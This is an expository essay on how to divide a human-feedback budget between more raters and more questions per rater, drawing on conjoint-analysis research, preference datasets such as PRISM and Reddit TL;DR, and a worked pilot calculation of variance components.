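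Johnson and Orme (1996), in *How Many Questions Should You Ask In Choice-Based Conjoint Studies?*, used data from 21 commercial studies to examine whether it is better to ask 1,000 people one question each or 100 people ten questions each. The studies had between 50 and 1,205 respondents, who each completed 8 to 20 tasks, for a total of about 100,000 tasks. Sawtooth Software, which sells the program that collected the data, published the analysis.

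Johnson and Orme split each study's respondents randomly in half, estimated average partworths from each half, and defined the error as one minus the squared correlation between the two sets of estimates. Using all of the tasks instead of half multiplied this error by 0.72 on average. Doubling the sample multiplies a standard error by about 0.707, so they concluded that extra tasks work about as well as extra respondents.

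This comparison overstates the benefit of extra tasks. When the correlation is high, the error (one minus the squared correlation) behaves like a variance, so doubling the respondents should nearly halve it. If r is the correlation between the halves, twice as many respondents would raise it to 2r/(1 + r). A correlation of 0.95 would become 0.974, and the error would fall from 9.8% to 5.1%. Across the 20 studies with the necessary figures, the formula multiplies the error by 0.54 on average. Doubling the respondents would therefore have removed about 46% of the error, whereas doubling the tasks removed 28%.

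Still, the extra tasks were useful. In the largest study, where 1,205 people completed 12 tasks each, the figures imply that the within-rater variance W was about 15 times the between-rater variance B. At that ratio, asking 100 people ten questions each gives an average with a variance 56% higher than asking 1,000 people one question each. At the ratio of 4 used in the earlier examples, it would be 180% higher.

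Long interviews also take less time per answer. Respondents needed about 35 seconds for the first task and about 12 seconds for each of the last few. One person completed 20 tasks in roughly five minutes, while 20 people who each did only a first task would need almost 12 minutes in total, plus the time to recruit them.

### Estimating individuals from short questionnaires

Johnson and Orme estimated averages. To estimate each person's own partworths by least squares, a researcher needs more answers from that person than there are attributes, which makes questionnaires for complicated products very long. Hierarchical Bayes, a form of partial pooling, gets around this by assuming that people's weights come from a common distribution:

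w_h ~ Normal(w̄, V)

Here w̄ is the average set of weights and V describes how much people differ. The method estimates w̄, V and every w_h together.

Lenk, DeSarbo and colleagues (1996), in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*, tested how short the questionnaires could be by randomly deleting some of real respondents' answers to a full set of product profiles. Hierarchical Bayes could still estimate each person's weights (partworths) and the differences between people when too few answers remained for separate least-squares estimates. This is possible because the method assumes a distribution for the weights, whereas the earlier minimums per rater apply when the weights can take any value.

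Lenk and colleagues also worked out how to divide a budget when the goal is to describe how people differ. If everyone evaluates the same profiles and people differ a lot relative to the noise in their answers, the best design has more people and fewer profiles per person. The cost-adjusted optimum for estimating an average shifts in the same direction. In their other design, the researcher divides a balanced set of profiles into blocks and gives different blocks to different people. Giving each person fewer profiles then does not reduce accuracy if enough additional people answer each block.

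Hein, Kurz and Steiner (2020), in *Analyzing the capabilities of the HB logit model for choice-based conjoint analysis*, simulated studies with different numbers of respondents, tasks and attributes. With few partworths to estimate, they could reduce the number of respondents or tasks noticeably without much harm. With many partworths and little information per person, the method began to break down when more than one of the three factors was at an extreme. So a developer with a long list of features can probably use few raters or short sessions, but not both.

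### Fatigue and learning

Lenk and colleagues assumed that the length of a questionnaire doesn't affect the quality of the answers, though they say most research indicates that quality falls as people go on. If it does, short questionnaires are even more attractive.

Random error, at least, doesn't seem to grow much over a typical conjoint interview. In the studies Johnson and Orme analysed, answers to later tasks were slightly more reliable than earlier ones, with no decline up to 20 tasks. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports only a limited loss of response quality among respondents from two online panels who were given up to 30 tasks.

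But the weight people give to different attributes can change during a survey even while their answers stay reliable. In Johnson and Orme's larger studies, brand mattered 1.93 times as much as price at the first task, but the two mattered equally by the tenth. The shift was much smaller among respondents who had already done another conjoint exercise, which suggests that it came from learning how to compare products. Johnson and Orme didn't know whether the early or the late answers were closer to real purchases.

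Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues (2022), in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*, tracked mouse and eye movements while people chose between products, or between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later. As the questions went on, people relied increasingly on shortcuts suited to the task. For instance, someone who is always offered $20 now or a larger sum later may start to consider only the dollars gained per day of waiting. With more questions, the estimates of people's preferences became more precise but could become less useful for predicting choices outside the questionnaire. The accuracy of those predictions peaked after as few as seven questions.

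Seven was the low end of what Li and colleagues found, so it isn't a general limit. They also point out that practice could make answers more realistic when the real decision is repetitive, like choosing what to watch on Netflix. The risk is probably greater for chatbots, because raters compare replies side by side for hours, while most users read a single reply. A rater who has learned to pick the longer or tidier reply would look consistent, and asking them more questions would only measure that shortcut more precisely.

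Surveys can also get more from each rater by asking for a second choice, since a full ranking links several comparisons to one person. In six of the conjoint studies, a second choice took only 14% as long as a first. However, the partworths from second choices understated the appeal of people's favourite brands, prices and other attributes. Simulated respondents didn't show this bias, so the cause is probably psychological. Johnson and Orme advise using first choices only.

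### Two datasets with opposite splits

Cai and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling on two datasets with nearly opposite splits, PRISM and the Reddit summaries (Reddit TL;DR). The first two rows below give the sizes after they removed people with too few answers. The last two use the variance formula, again with B = 0.01 and W = 0.04, and count each PRISM dialogue as one answer.

| | PRISM | Reddit TL;DR |
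|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,287 | 40 |
| Answers per rater | about 6 dialogues | about 3,750 pairs |
| Total | about 7,700 | about 150,000 |
| Variance of the average | 0.000013 | 0.000250 |
| Equivalent number of independent answers | about 3,900 | about 200 |

PRISM is far more useful than Reddit TL;DR for estimating an average preference, despite having about a twentieth as many answers. The number of answers in PRISM depends on what counts as one. Raj extracted 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants, about 19 each, but pairs from the same dialogue are not independent. PRISM's participants come from 75 countries but aren't necessarily representative of any one country. According to Raj, Community Alignment, a multilingual dataset from 2025, uses representative samples and replies selected to differ from one another. Such replies should give fewer lopsided choices, and so more information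 per query.

Datasets with many comparisons from a few raters are better for learning what each rater wants. With thousands of pairs from one person, a developer can fit that person's reward separately. Six dialogues are too few for this, and they also make it hard to tell whom a personalised model serves badly. Meta Reward Modeling was right 37.9% of the time on the tenth of PRISM users for whom it did worst. But if every user had ten test choices and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the worst tenth would still average about 37% by chance.

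Reddit TL;DR has many answers per rater, but at most 40 shared features can be learned from it. PRISM covers far more tastes but has few answers per rater for testing the features. Cai and colleagues' comparison gives some idea of how much this matters. To imitate limited feedback, they trained on 20 Reddit raters with 100 or 150 pairs each. All three methods below use features from the same existing reward model, and the figures are accuracy on new users.

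| Training data | Pooled model | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Reddit, 100 pairs per rater | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit, 150 pairs per rater | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Personalisation helps a little more on Reddit, though the differences are about the size of the variation between runs, and the two tasks aren't the same. On PRISM, LoRe does slightly worse than a pooled model in this comparison, whereas Bose and colleagues reported a 10-point advantage. Their result was the main evidence that shared features can be learned from fewer than four answers per rater, and that evidence now looks much weaker.

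### Should raters see the same items?

Designers also choose how much raters' questions overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues' method needs overlap to learn features from scratch, but overlap makes an estimate of the average less precise.

To see by how much, we can divide the within-rater variance into a part Q, which comes from differences between questions, and a remainder W′. With q different questions, each answered equally often, the variance of the average is

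B/m + Q/q + W′/(mn)

Let B be 0.01, and let Q and W′ be 0.02 each, which sum to the earlier W. If 50 raters answer 20 questions each, the variance is 0.00024 when all 1,000 questions are different. When everyone answers the same 20, it is 0.00122, about five times as much, because 20 questions are a small sample of what the system will face.

Shared questions are better for comparing raters because they remove Q from the difference between two raters' averages. If two people answer different questions, one may seem harder to please only because that person saw worse options.

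*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a question's content can hide a rater's habits and that averaging many answers reveals them. Four annotators labelled the same pairs of sentences and explained their labels. The researchers then used a classifier to identify who had written the explanations. After they removed much of what came from the sentences themselves, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time from one annotation and 96.4% from the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. Explanations reveal more of a person's style than choices do, so preference data may need more than 50 answers per rater to identify raters as accurately.

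Another reason to repeat questions is to find which ones divide people. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, measured how many raters per question this takes. The data came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether the first sentence in each of 3,113 pairs implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli trained a language model on labels from 3 to 100 people per pair to predict the share of people giving each answer, and scored it in two ways. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones. Entropy correlation measures whether the model is most uncertain about the pairs on which people disagree most.

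The table shows how much of the improvement was achieved with each number of raters, where 0% is training on the majority label alone and 100% is training on every rater's labels. The last two columns come from repeating the experiment on the chatbot safety ratings in DICES, where the full set was 58 raters per item.

| Raters per item | ChaosNLI: KL | ChaosNLI: entropy correlation | DICES: KL | DICES: entropy correlation |
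|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

KL divergence depends mostly on the share of the most popular answer, which a few raters can estimate. Entropy also depends on the rarer answers. Suppose people split 62%, 25% and 13% among three answers. Three raters have a 66% chance of missing the rarest answer, ten have a 25% chance, and 20 have a 6% chance.

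A simple statistical correction can replace many raters when measuring KL divergence, but not when measuring entropy correlation. Adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to every answer, so that none has a share of zero, brought the KL divergence with ten raters to 0.137, against 0.136 with 100. It made no significant difference to the entropy correlation. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 annotators per item are enough to estimate reasonably reliably how polarised the annotators are.

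These figures don't mean that a developer should collect 20 answers per item, because Kohli kept the items fixed and every additional rater enlarged the budget. A budget of 1,000 answers would cover 333 items with three raters each but only 50 items with 20. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) held the budget fixed, using labels for emotions in conversations. Spreading the labels evenly across items beat concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budget settings, significantly so at 14. In three datasets, a second additional label on the same item improved predictions by only about a third as much as the first. The paper recommends spreading labels evenly only for projects that want broad coverage.

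### Choosing the next question or rater

A developer doesn't have to fix the whole plan in advance. Conjoint researchers have procedures that use a respondent's earlier answers to choose the next question, as Shenfeld and colleagues did for new users. Their chosen questions clearly beat random ones on the same budget. But the comparison held the person fixed, so it doesn't show whether the next question should go to someone else.

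Simple arithmetic suggests that choosing raters this way gains less. If all raters are equally consistent, the next answer is most useful from whoever has answered least, so the queries end up split evenly. If they differ, the average error variance of the raters' means is lowest when each rater's share of the queries is proportional to the standard deviation of their answers. For example, if half the raters have a standard deviation of 0.2 and half 0.1, and the average is 20 queries each, the first group should answer about 27 each and the second about 13. This lowers the average error variance by only 10% from an even split, and the developer first has to find out which raters are inconsistent. Unless the model corrects for it, raters who answer more also count for more in a pooled average.

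Adaptive rules for items have a different weakness in that they can miss disagreement. Suppose a developer collects three answers per item and asks for more only where they differ. On an item where people split 62%, 25% and 13%, three raters agree about a quarter of the time, so the rule would treat many divisive items as settled.

### A worked pilot

The best split depends on B and W, so a developer can start with a small pilot. Suppose ten raters each answer ten randomly drawn comparisons on the five-point scale, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their averages are 0.40, 0.475, 0.525, 0.55, 0.575, 0.65, 0.65, 0.70, 0.725 and 0.75.

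W is the easier variance to estimate. The developer calculates the variance of each rater's ten answers and takes the average, which we can suppose is 0.050. The variance of the ten averages is 0.013, but part of this is noise, because each average rests on only ten answers. Raj's method for estimating B subtracts the noise:

B = 0.013 − 0.050/10 = 0.008

If the result is negative, the method sets B to zero, but in a pilot this small, a zero wouldn't be good evidence that everyone agrees. The raters should also see different questions. If all ten had the same ones, differences between questions would raise W without spreading the raters' averages, and the subtraction would remove too much.

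With 25 minutes of setup per rater and one minute per answer, the optimal number of queries per rater for estimating the average is √(25 × 0.050/0.008), or about 12. A further 1,000 minutes would then be enough for 27 raters.

An estimate of B from ten people is imprecise. If raters' averages are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for B runs from about 0.001 to 0.039, and the optimum could be anywhere from 6 to more than 30 queries. Even so, using 12 queries raises the variance over the best possible design by only 9% if the true B is at the top of the interval, and by 27% if it is at the bottom.

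If the budget later grows, most of the increase should go to new raters. For ranking language models, *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) similarly recommends increasing the number of judges in proportion to the number of comparisons, which keeps n constant. Spreading the comparisons over more judges improved the ranking when there were many comparisons in total, but could make it worse when there were few.

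The developer may want to estimate more than the average. The next table uses the pilot's estimates to compare three ways to divide the 1,000 minutes. The error for one rater is the typical error after partial pooling. The last two columns concern shared features. One gives the number of answers left to test the features if each rater's first seven answers are used only to fit seven personal weights, and the other gives the chance of recruiting at least one person with a taste that 5% of people have.

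| Split (m × n) | Error in the average | Error for one rater | Answers that test the features | Chance of including a 5% taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 × 12 | 0.021 | 0.052 | 135 | 75% |
| 20 × 25 | 0.022 | 0.040 | 360 | 64% |
| 13 × 49 | 0.026 | 0.030 | 546 | 49% |

Moving from 12 to 25 queries per rater hardly affects the average and leaves more than twice as many answers to test the features. However, it somewhat increases the risk of missing unusual tastes, and the longer session gives raters more time to develop shortcuts. The developer can check for shortcuts in the pilot by randomising the question order and comparing each rater's first five answers with their last five.
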